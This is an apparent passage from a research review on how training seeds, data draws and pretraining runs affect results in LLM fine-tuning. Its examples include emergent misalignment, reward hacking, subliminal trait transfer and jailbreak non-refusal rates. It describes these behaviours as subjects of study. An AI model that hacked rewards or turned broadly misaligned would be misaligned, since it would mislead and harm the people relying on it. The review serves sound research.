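In reinforcement learning, the seed can matter more because it influences the training data. If a model happens to sample a good strategy early, the reward makes it use that strategy more often. With another seed, the same model may find that strategy much later, or never.

*Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) describes a method that adjusts an image shown to the model instead of the model's weights. Every run started from the same image, and the seed changed only the order of the prompts and the answers sampled during training. On one benchmark, ToolMind, three runs still scored between 68.4% and 83.2%. LoRA and a learned text prompt, which are more conventional methods, varied by no more than 1.6 points on that benchmark.

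Other studies found that seeds mattered little compared with the effect they measured. *MLToolBench* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter agent to do machine-learning work, and *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) used it to train a model on questions with images. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared two forms of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, to make a model's descriptions of internal activations more accurate.

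| Study | Runs per method | Standard deviation between runs | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MLToolBench* | 3 | 1.0 points (comparison method) | 20.8 points on familiar kinds of task, 5.0 on others |
| *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* | 3 | 0.03 points | 3.9 points |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | 3 | 0.5 points (new method), 1.4 (comparison) | 4.4 points |
| *Faithful Activation Verbalization* | 5 | 0.010 (in the gain itself) | 0.089 |

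The overall standard deviation of 0.03 points is partly a coincidence. Across the three runs, the standard deviation was 0.27 points on mathematics and 0.24 on general questions, but the runs that did better on one did worse on the other, so the differences cancelled in the overall average. If the two scores had varied independently, the overall standard deviation would have been about 0.18. That is still far smaller than the gain of 3.9 points, although *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* did not repeat the training of its comparison model.

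Every run in *MLToolBench* started from the same supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, so the standard deviation leaves out any variation from that earlier stage. If another team followed the whole recipe from the beginning, its results might differ more than the standard deviation suggests.

At the other extreme, *What Broke & Why* estimates that its reinforcement-learning runs vary so much that about a hundred seeds would be needed to support a claim of a 2-point improvement. A standard power calculation gives about a hundred seeds per method if the standard deviation between runs is about 5 points. No single figure for seed variance would fit both these runs and the studies in the table.

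The ranking of two methods can be stable across seeds on one measure but change with the seed on another. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained a mathematics model with a new method and a standard one, using three seeds each. With 256 attempts per problem, the new method solved more problems with every seed, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. With one attempt, it scored higher with one seed and lower with the other two. It did better on both measures only with seed 42, which was used in the paper's main experiment.

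One seed may give better results than others by chance, but researchers also often adjust a method while looking at results from a single seed, which can make that seed's results misleadingly good. To account for this, *Learning Where It Matters* reports the seed used during development separately and averages results over three new seeds.

Most of this evidence concerns capabilities. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) is an exception. It studied political preferences, repeating five training sequences on three models with three seeds. The typical standard deviation of the model's agreement score across seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but this effect did not reliably persist when reinforcement learning followed it.

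The evidence is thinner for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* tested a way to prevent it, mostly with single-seed runs far shorter than those in the original work. It found no hacking in its new tests, but notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) used models small enough to train on an ordinary processor, which made it practical to run up to ten seeds per condition. When one condition accidentally ran past ten, the analysis kept only ten for every condition, regardless of the results. This rule matters because adding seeds until the result looks right produces too many false positives. It is unknown whether seed variance in such small models resembles that in large ones.

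### Runs that collapse

With some fine-tuning recipes, most runs give similar results but an occasional one does much worse. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* may have found such a case when it fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs differed only in the adapter's starting values and the order of the training examples. On 1,000 questions in mathematics, common sense and logic, they scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

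The low run scored 35.6% on logic, while the others scored 56.2% and 54.0%. It also left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. In one logic test, a model recognised 85% of true statements as true with one seed but only 17% with another, because with the second seed it answered "unknown" to most of them.

The 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect the project had measured, and the researchers withdrew five conclusions they had written down. Even 7.7 points is a lenient threshold, because the standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.4, or 6.2 points, and would have to exceed about 12 points to be significant. The researchers kept one smaller effect, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes, because the comparison used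 15 separately trained models.

These scores measure capability. The behaviour most important to the project was stable, with all three models reasoning almost entirely in Greek, although a measure near its maximum has little room to vary. The omitted answer lines show that the rate of failures to follow instructions can vary as much as accuracy does.

One run in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* collapsed on a mathematics benchmark. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment consistently across seeds in only two of twelve open models.

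A mean and standard deviation describe such results badly. The three Greek scores have a mean of 73.8%, which is more than 2 points from any of them. In an invented safety example, a recipe produces a model that misbehaves on 5% of questions in nine runs out of ten, and on 45% in the tenth. The mean is 9% and the standard deviation is 12 points. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is −3% to 21%, which includes impossible values and leaves out the bad run.

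With only a few runs, the summary is even less reliable. A team that trains three models has a 73% chance (0.9³) of getting no bad run, in which case it would report 5% misbehaviour with almost no variation. If one of the three is bad, the team would report a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of 23 points. Readers could not learn from either report that the recipe usually works and fails one time in ten.

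It is better to show every run, as *Wrong the Same Way* does with one dot per seed, and to count failures separately. The team should define failure before looking at the results. One failure in three runs, as in the Greek study, is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

A record with no failures also leaves a lot of room for doubt. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that five runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)⁵. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

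(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Five good runs therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 45%. For three runs the limit is 63%, and for ten it is 26%. (The limit of 37% for eight runs in *Probe with Participation Trophies* matches a two-sided interval. The one-sided calculation used here gives 31%.)

More test questions would not lower these limits. If all the runs used the same training data and starting model, the limits apply only to new seeds with that data and model. To show with 95% confidence that a recipe fails less than 5% of the time, a team would need 59 runs without a failure.

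## Redrawing the training data

Most of the repeated runs in the previous section reused one file of training examples. Their spread shows how much a result depends on the training seed, but not how much it would change with different examples.

### Three kinds of data change

Researchers who say they tried "different data" may mean any of three things:

- Subsampling is drawing another random subset from a fixed pool, such as 5,000 of 6,000 existing examples.
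- Regeneration is running the generating process again, with the same generator model and the same instructions, to get newly written examples.
- Redesign is changing the process itself, for example its generator, its format or its subject.

Subsampling and regeneration are random draws from a process the team can describe. If a recipe includes that process, the variance between draws belongs in the error bar. Redesigning the data usually creates a different intervention. If medical and financial advice have different effects, readers need to see both results, because an error bar that averaged over the two subjects would hide the difference.

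In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes unrelated text such as lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on that text picks up the trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) generated one dataset per trait and trained five students on it. The seed set the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples, but the paper notes that "it does not resample the teacher-generated dataset". The 95% intervals therefore reflect only the variation among students trained on the same text. The study's main conclusion depends less on any one dataset, because it concerns whether transfer occurs across many traits, each with its own dataset. Compute was probably not a serious obstacle to redrawing the data, since generation, training and testing together averaged under half an hour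 on one graphics card.

### Nesting seeds within datasets

All the runs on one file share whatever is unusual about that file. The shared part cancels when the team compares the runs with one another, so no number of new seeds can reveal it. To separate the two sources, a team has to make several datasets and train several seeds on each. In this invented example, four datasets come from the same process:

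| Dataset | Effect in three runs (points) | Average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 10, 11 | 10 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| C | 6, 7, 8 | 7 |
| D | 10, 12, 14 | 12 |

The variances between runs on the same dataset are 1, 1, 1 and 4, which average 1.75. This average estimates σ²ₛ plus a little measurement noise. The variance between the four dataset averages is 9.67, which estimates σ²ₜ plus a third of σ²ₛ, because each average covers three runs. The estimate of σ²ₜ is therefore 9.67 − 1.75/3, or about 9.1. The standard deviation is 3.0 points between datasets and 1.3 points between seeds.

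A team that made only dataset B would report an effect of 5 points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 7.5. That interval excludes 8.5, the average effect over the four datasets, and running more seeds would only narrow it around 5.

Using a new dataset for every run still gives a more precise estimate of the average effect. Twelve datasets with one run each would give a standard error of about 0.95 points, compared with 1.6 for the design in the table. Nesting is useful when the team wants to know which source of variance to spend money on reducing next.

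*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) uses a nested design for a related problem, machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget part of its training data. The study estimated how much the result depends on the seed of the original training and on the seed of the unlearning step. In its experiments on image classifiers, the original training seed caused more of the variation for most methods, so the study recommends repeating the original training.

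### Random and selected subsets

Large random subsets of the same pool tend to give similar results, even when the individual examples differ widely. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The resulting models gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate.

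They then ranked the examples with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a behaviour. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. They trained twelve models for each filtering experiment, combining four adapter initialisations with three data orderings, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain these differences.

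The two findings are compatible because a random subset averages over many examples. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by influence and trained on each tenth separately, the results ranged from about 20 points below a random tenth to about 20 points above it. If the ten results are evenly spaced, their standard deviation is about 13 points. If misalignment also depends only on the average influence of the examples, results from random tenths of 590 examples would have a standard deviation of 13/√590, or about 0.5 points. This estimate is rough because it leaves out interactions between examples.

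*Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) found the same averaging in a tiny language model, where variation between random subsets fell quickly as the subsets grew. It did not test alignment, and a behaviour that depends on a few rare examples could vary more between subsets.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much resampling the training documents changed their results in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about what a grader or a user prefers, such as one style of Python code over another, and measured how far the models' behaviour followed each preference. Across five fine-tunes, each on documents resampled from the same pool, the measured rates were within 6 percentage points of one another partway through training and within 4 at the end. These differences include variation from the choice of documents,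 the training seed and sampling noise.

Their main results use one fine-tune per setting, so the range helps readers judge them. Training that rewarded cheating on coding tests increased the grader's measured pull from 29 to 83 points in one model and from 0 to 7 in another. The 54-point rise is far larger than the variation in the check, but the 7-point rise is not clearly so. However, Højmark and colleagues used the same documents before and after the cheating training, which should cancel some of the variance from the data, much as asking two models the same questions cancels differences in difficulty.

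### Regenerated datasets

Regenerating the training data can change a result more than subsampling it, because generated examples are often related. A pipeline may expand a few seed examples into thousands of training examples, so a quirk in one seed recurs many times. The dataset then contains fewer independent draws than examples, as happens when test questions are written from shared seed prompts.

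In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating the effects of data draws from those of training seeds. They asked teacher models to love a particular animal and continue lists of numbers, then trained students on 10,000 of the results. Most of their experiments used six generation seeds, and they found that the generation seed mattered much more than the training seed. Evidently, 10,000 examples were too few to average out the differences between datasets.

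This may be an extreme case. Earlier research traced subliminal learning to the few places where the teacher's numbers differ from those the student would have predicted, and chance could easily affect how many such places a dataset contains. In a dataset of bad medical advice, almost every example shows the bad behavior, so the effect may depend less on which examples are drawn.

Evidence on preference data is partial. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a system that chooses which two of several model-written answers to compare for each prompt. The researchers repeated this selection with five seeds, keeping the answers and their quality scores fixed, and the average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. In separate tests on an existing dataset, the standard deviation was 0.3 points when only the DPO training seed changed and 0.4 when they repeated a single seed.

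The variance with redrawn pairs was four times the variance between training seeds, but with five runs on each side, a ratio that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The difference was larger on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The standard deviation there was 1.0 points with redrawn pairs (for one of the two selection methods tested) and 0.1 with new training seeds. However, the two sets of runs used different datasets, and training on the redrawn pairs also had a much larger effect on TruthfulQA scores, which may explain some of the extra spread.

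*To See is Not to Master* (2026), which teaches models to use unfamiliar software libraries, generated new data and fine-tuned again four times for each of three models. Standard deviations were between 0.3 and 1.5 points. One model's average score was 48%, compared with 23% without the method, so chance in the data and training hardly affects the conclusion.

Very little comparable work exists on alignment training. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) used one corpus based on the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and one control corpus based on an invented handbook about careful work. The same pipeline made both corpora, which removes some unwanted differences between them, but each condition still has only one data draw.

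No published study appears to have regenerated a constitution-based corpus several times, trained several seeds on each version, and reported the variance between corpora and between seeds. The same seems to be true of synthetic documents and of preference data with newly written answers. Without such a study, it is unclear whether an interval based on training seeds covers most of the uncertainty in these recipes. A team that compares two sets of instructions for generating data, with one dataset from each, also cannot tell whether a better result comes from better instructions or from chance variation in the generated data.

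### The three seed sets of PT-ALIGN

One safety study did vary the start of its data pipeline. *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (Xu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PT-ALIGN, in which a model generates its own safety training data. The model starts from ten example instructions, one for each area of risk, and writes thousands more, each with a safe and a toxic answer. Training then makes the safe answers more likely and the toxic ones less likely.

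Xu and colleagues tested how much the starting examples matter by having Gemini 1.0 Pro write three sets of them and applying the method to Alpaca-13B with each set. They call these sets "seeds", which are distinct from training seeds and answer seeds. They report one result per set and conclude that the choice of set did not significantly affect the improvement.

The test has 221 multiple-choice questions in four categories. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

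| Seed set | Harmless (of 58) | Helpful (of 59) | Honest (of 61) | Other (of 43) | Total from the categories | Overall score in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 50 | 46 | 36 | 188 (85.07%) | 85.07% |
| 2 | 56 | 50 | 46 | 36 | 188 (85.07%) | 83.25% |
| 3 | 57 | 49 | 47 | 33 | 186 (84.16%) | 84.16% |

The harmlessness scores of 96.55% and 98.28% differ by one question, which is worth 1.7 points. The rows for sets 1 and 2 have the same score in every category but different overall scores. The overall score of 83.25% corresponds to 184 correct answers, four fewer than the total across the categories. Someone may have copied the first row's category scores into the second, or the overall score may be wrong. If the category scores were copied, the table contains only two real harmlessness results.

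In the paper's main results, Alpaca-13B started at 65.52% on harmlessness and gained 29.31 points, for a final score of 94.83%, or 55 of 58. Including this result, the harmlessness scores after training range from 55 to 57 correct answers, compared with 38 before it. This is good evidence that the large gain does not depend on one particular set of starting examples.

It is weak evidence of stability beyond that, because the scores are so close to the maximum. The three overall scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, but with only three values, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 5.7 points. A team could not use this table to decide whether a 2-point improvement in the method was real.

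### Changes of format, author and subject

Redesigning the data can change the effect far more than the random subsets above did. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of the prompts in three training datasets but kept their content. This made the data less effective at causing emergent misalignment in every model and dataset tested, by 52.5% on average.

The source of the answers matters as well. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, the model they were about to fine-tune. Across five training seeds, the resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the highest-voted or the lowest-voted human answers to the same chemistry questions. Both sets of answers caused broad misalignment, but the lowest-voted set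 caused more.

A team can also build an unwanted difference into its data by accident. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of aligned examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately. The researchers later traced most of this to the lengths of the responses in the training data. When they evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Regenerating the data would not expose such a problem if the process produced the same difference in length every time, and the researchers found it only by changing the process.

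Training subjects are hard to compare when each has only one model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct once on harmful medical advice, once on risky financial advice and once on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They sampled eight answers to each of 168 prompts. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

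Subject, dataset and training run all changed together, so these results do not establish that financial advice causes the most misalignment. All three runs used optimiser seed 0, but that does not make them comparable, because they were trained on different data. The medical model also received 397 training updates, while the other two each received 337.

The finance model scored 7.2 points above the sports model. With only one model per subject, this gap would not be significant, even with no measurement error, if differences in data and seeds gave models trained on the same subject a standard deviation of 2.6 points or more. That much variation is plausible, since the three Greek reasoning models in the previous section had a standard deviation of 4.4 points on a different kind of test, even though they shared their data. The finance model also had the highest rate on a separate test of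 nine prompts, but that result comes from the same model, so it adds no evidence about financial advice in general.

Haseeb and Tahir study parts of the network that the three models share. They do not claim that financial advice is worse, and they say that independent training runs are still needed. To compare the subjects, a team would treat them as a fixed facet, generate several datasets for each and train at least one model on every dataset.

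Reusing published files does not show how results vary across data draws. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* introduced the medical, finance and sports datasets, and Zhang and colleagues also used datasets from the same team. Groups that share these files vary the training run, and often the starting model, but not the data draw. If they all found finance to be the worst subject, the cause could still be something peculiar to the finance file.

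## The starting model: pretraining run, family and size

A fine-tuned model inherits much of its behaviour from its starting model. Most teams start from released weights, such as those of Llama 3.1 8B, and anyone who repeats their recipe will use the same weights. A recipe claim that names the released model can therefore treat its pretraining run as fixed. The pretraining run becomes a random facet when a developer wants to know whether a recipe will work on its next model, or when the intervention changes pretraining itself. In both cases, the claim covers pretraining runs that haven't happened yet.

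Few teams can afford to repeat pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Chang and colleagues avoided most of the cost by using DataDecide, a public collection of small language models. They used 25 pretraining data recipes that differ in the source of the text and how it is filtered and mixed. For each recipe, DataDecide provides three models with 1 billion parameters that differ only in their pretraining seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave two copies of each of these 75 models the same safety training, using a different post-training seed for each copy to change only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

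### How often the models fail to refuse

Each model gave 20 answers to each of 3,212 prompts that try to get a harmful request past its safety training. A judge model decided whether each answer was a refusal, and the share that were not is the non-refusal rate. The differences between the 150 models' overall rates divide as follows:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval | Standard deviation (points) |
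|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% | 3.5 |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16–59% | 2.7 |
| Post-training seed within a run | 19% | 11–37% | 2.1 |

Only the shares, not the standard deviations, are corrected for the judge's errors. Omitting the correction changes the shares by no more than 2 points.

The intervals are wide because they are based on only 25 recipes, and they overlap too much to rank the three sources. The shares also depend on the judge and the prompts. With a second judge model, the shares were 23% for the recipe, 49% for the pretraining run and 28% for the post-training seed. On harmless prompts, where refusing is the mistake, they were 12% for the recipe, 72% for the pretraining run and 16% for the seed.

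Post-training seeds that start from the same pretraining run share that run's effect, so adding seeds does not average out the variance between runs. An estimate of a recipe's average rate from one model has a variance of 2.7² between pretraining runs plus 2.1² between post-training seeds, or 11.7, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points. Four post-training seeds on the same pretraining run reduce the standard error only to 2.9 points, while three pretraining runs with one seed each reduce it to 2.0. Reducing it to 1 point would take 12 pretraining runs. When Chang and colleagues compared recipes using one model from each, 23% of the comparisons ranked the two recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages.

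These figures provide a rough standard for judging the effects of interventions in pretraining. The difference between two models from separate pretraining runs of the same recipe, each post-trained once, would have a standard deviation of √2 × 3.44, or 4.9 points. A gap between two such models would have to exceed about 9.5 points to be significant. If answers to moral dilemmas vary between runs about as much as refusals do here, the 2.2-point gap that Minder and colleagues found in their smaller models could easily be due to chance, but the 18.2-point gap in their larger models probably is not.

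### Which prompts the models fail on

Two models can have the same overall non-refusal rate but fail on different prompts. To measure this, Chang and colleagues correlated the non-refusal rates of each pair of models across the 3,212 prompts. The correlation doesn't depend on either model's overall rate, so it reflects the interaction between models and prompts, whereas the table above describes shifts across all prompts.

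Each rate comes from only 20 answers, so sampling noise would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly. The standard correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the observed correlation *r* by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities:

corrected *r* = *r*/√(ρₐρᵦ)

A model's reliability, ρ, is how well its rates would agree with those from another 20 answers by the same model. Chang and colleagues estimated it by correlating the rates from odd-numbered and even-numbered answers. Each half contains ten answers, so they used the formula 2*h*/(1 + *h*) to convert this correlation, *h*, to the value for 20 answers. For the models they studied most closely, the reliabilities were about 0.945 and the observed correlation within one pretraining run was 0.930. The corrected correlation is 0.930/0.945, or 0.984.

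They also checked the correction by repeating the post-training of twelve models from the same starting weights with the same seed, changing only how the work was spread over the processors. The rates of each model and its repeat had an average correlation of 0.945 before correction and 0.9999 after.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Chance that a prompt failing at least 90% of the time on one model does so on the other |
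|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run (different post-training seeds) | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Changing the pretraining run but keeping the data recipe lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The researchers had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the pretraining seed, so they did not design the analysis to favour this result. Changing only the run had a similar effect in smaller models, lowering the correlation by 0.204 with 150 million parameters and 0.211 with 300 million.

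A judge that made the same mistake on two nearly identical models could inflate their correlation. In an audit of the judge used here, human labellers agreed with only about 53% of its non-refusal verdicts, and correcting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. But when two authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, the correlation was still 0.156 higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294, without the noise correction).

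The data recipe accounts for the largest estimated share of the variation in how often models fail, but it has little influence on which prompts they fail on, since a recipe can raise the failure rate on most prompts at once. The pretraining run affects both how often models fail and on which prompts. Based on the published figures, if prompts varied independently, the interaction between pretraining run and prompt would add a standard deviation of about 2 points to a model's average over 50 prompts, and about a quarter of a point over 3,212. Using more prompts would not reduce the 2.7-point shift that a pretraining run causes across all prompts.

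The interaction also affects teams that select difficult prompts by testing one model. For each model, Chang and colleagues used half of its answers to pick the tenth of prompts it failed most often, then scored it on the other half. A second model from the same pretraining run failed on those prompts almost exactly as often as the first. A model from another run of the same recipe failed about 7% less often. If a team chose prompts this way and then tried an intervention on a new pretraining run, failures would tend to fall by about 7% even if the intervention did nothing.

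### Repeating a pretraining seed

The 0.984 might reflect a shared pretraining seed rather than shared weights. To test this, Chang and colleagues repeated one of DataDecide's pretraining runs twice, with the same initial weights and data order. In short tests, the weights of such runs differed after the first step, which is consistent with the rounding differences in graphics processors described earlier. By the end of training, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed.

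After safety training, models from these same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a run. Repeating the seed therefore recovered less than a fifth of the extra similarity that comes from sharing the run. Even this small advantage may not be general, because on harmless prompts the same-seed runs were less alike than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). These results all come from repeating a single original run.

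A developer who wants to hold the pretraining run fixed therefore has to keep the weights. For the same reason, a team that pretrains one model with an intervention and one without it probably gains little by giving both the same seed. The team would match the two models better by training one model partway, saving a checkpoint, and continuing from it both with and without the intervention. This only works for interventions that can start after pretraining has begun.

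### The same pretraining run with different safety data

All 150 models were trained on the same safety data. When Chang and colleagues replaced it with an equal amount from other public sources, two models from the same pretraining run, one trained on the original data and one on the replacement, correlated at only 0.558, well below the 0.811 for different pretraining runs with the same safety data. They had predicted a value above 0.811, and because the result was lower, they limited their conclusion to models with the same post-training. The original safety data included training prompts from one of the test's sources, and nearly all of the drop occurred on that source's prompts.

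The 150 models also include no baseline without safety training, so the variance components describe outcome levels rather than the effect of safety training. The variance of an effect would depend on how much the intervention's effect differs between starting models.

Chang and colleagues changed the safety data with three data recipes, which gives some evidence of that interaction. The change lowered the average non-refusal rate, as scored by the judge, by 24 points with one recipe, 16 with another and 14 with the third. Each figure is an average over three pretraining runs. Variation between post-training seeds would produce differences of only about 2 points between these effects, so the change probably helped some starting models more than others. However, it helped with all three recipes, which are closely related because two of them are mixtures that include the third.

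### Size as a trend

Researchers choose model sizes, like model families, rather than sampling them at random, so a variance component for size would mostly reflect which sizes they chose. Adding one very large model to a set of small ones could make this component several times larger without any change to the intervention.

Size is better treated as a fixed condition, with a separate result for each model, or as a trend. In a trend, the effect is modelled as

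effect = α + β × log₁₀(size) + family + run

where β is the change in the effect for each tenfold increase in size and the last term is chance variation between training runs. The slope has a meaning that a variance across sizes lacks, and a reader can use it to judge a model that the study did not test. Estimating it requires several sizes within each family. Otherwise the slope also absorbs differences in pretraining data, architecture and post-training.

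Schreiber and Goldstein provide the best data on how emergent misalignment varies with model size. They fine-tuned twelve open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code, to distinguish the effect of insecure code from the general effects of fine-tuning. They used two seeds and tested the models on their benchmark of 240 unfinished sentences, with a judge scoring the completions from 0 to 10. In this table, a positive effect means that insecure code made the model less aligned than secure code did.

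| Model | Parameters (billions) | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | +0.29 (p = 0.289) | +0.24 (p = 0.376) |
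| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 (p = 0.274) | +0.28 (p = 0.265) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | +0.22 (p = 0.287) | +0.18 (p = 0.387) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | +0.07 (p = 0.853) | no result |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | +0.11 (p = 0.732) | +0.35 (p = 0.299) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 (p = 0.151) | −0.48 (p = 0.653) |

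Two models show significant emergent misalignment on both seeds, three on one seed and seven on neither. (The paper's text counts six in the last group, because Llama-3.1-8B has no result for the second seed.)

### What two seeds can establish

Schreiber and Goldstein call the three models with one significant result "inconsistent", but a significant result on only one of two seeds does not show that the seeds differ. That requires a test of the difference between them. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9 points, so the difference of 0.95 points between its seeds has a standard error of about 1.4 and is far from significant. The other two models have exact p-values for only one seed, but if each model's two seeds had similar standard errors, neither difference would be significant.

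DeepSeek-V3.1 has the largest gap between seeds, 1.36 points, yet it is classified as consistent. The strongest statistical evidence of a difference is for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is classified as showing no effect. Its two effects have opposite signs and differ by 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.25 (p ≈ 0.005). Even this difference could be due to chance, because the smallest of eleven such p-values would be this low about 5% of the time if there were no real differences.

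Two seeds also give almost no information about the variance between runs. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the estimate is 0.96 points and the interval is 0.4 to 31 points, on a ten-point scale.

Pooling the models gives a better estimate of seed variance, provided that the variance is similar in all of them. The eleven models with two results give a combined standard deviation of 0.53 points, with an interval from about 0.4 to 0.9. Some models may vary more than others, and judging by the p-values, noise in the evaluation could account for most of the 0.53. This is a reason to report the effect size for every seed, as the paper's table does, rather than rely on the number of significant results.

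### Size and family

Across the twelve open models and GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and average effect (p = 0.012). With 13 models, the 95% interval is about 0.19 to 0.89. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so they used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. They counted all the parameters of models that activate only part of their network for each word, such as DeepSeek-V3.1. Counting only the active parameters would put these models much lower on the size scale.

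The trend depends heavily on the largest models, as the authors acknowledge. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation between size and the effects in the table is only about 0.3, which is far from significant. The same calculation for all 13 models gives 0.79, somewhat above the published figure. The authors suggest that there may be a threshold near 200 billion parameters, but 13 models are too few to distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise.

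A straight line fitted to the 13 effects rises by about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in model size. The effects scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, more than twice what the pooled variation between seeds would produce in an average of two seeds. Other differences between the models must therefore also matter.

The apparent effect of size could instead be an effect of family. Both 671-billion-parameter models are DeepSeek models, and one is the base version of the other, so they are not independent observations. The study includes no smaller DeepSeek model, so the effect of family cannot be separated from that of size. The other three families provide some support for a size effect, since in each of them a model of the largest size has the largest average effect. But the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models have average effects of 1.53 and −0.02, a larger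 gap than the one between the smallest and largest Qwen models.

The amount of effective training may also vary with size. Schreiber and Goldstein set a separate learning rate for each model and found that misalignment tends to appear late in fine-tuning, after the model has mostly learned to write insecure code. The last checkpoint without a significant effect was at step 8 of 40 in DeepSeek-V3.1. In Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base, for the seed that showed an effect, that checkpoint was at steps 28 and 32 respectively. Larger models may reach the same point sooner, in which case some of the smaller ones would show the effect with longer training. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, 76.5% of its misalignment disappeared while it kept nearly all of the coding behaviour.

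### Interaction between model and dataset

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports emergent misalignment in all nine models tested, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's study, where no model in that size range showed the effect on both seeds.

The most obvious difference is the training data. Turner and colleagues used their medical, financial and sports datasets instead of insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein's own results suggest this matters, since all twelve of their open models became significantly misaligned on the same benchmark when fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. The measurements also differ. Turner and colleagues used the eight selected questions, which probably draw out more misalignment than most.

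One explanation is an interaction between model and dataset, where the difference between two datasets' effects depends on which model is trained on them. For instance, insecure code might cause broad misalignment only in large models, while bad medical advice causes it in models of any size. A study with one dataset cannot detect this interaction, so its conclusion about model size may not hold for other data.

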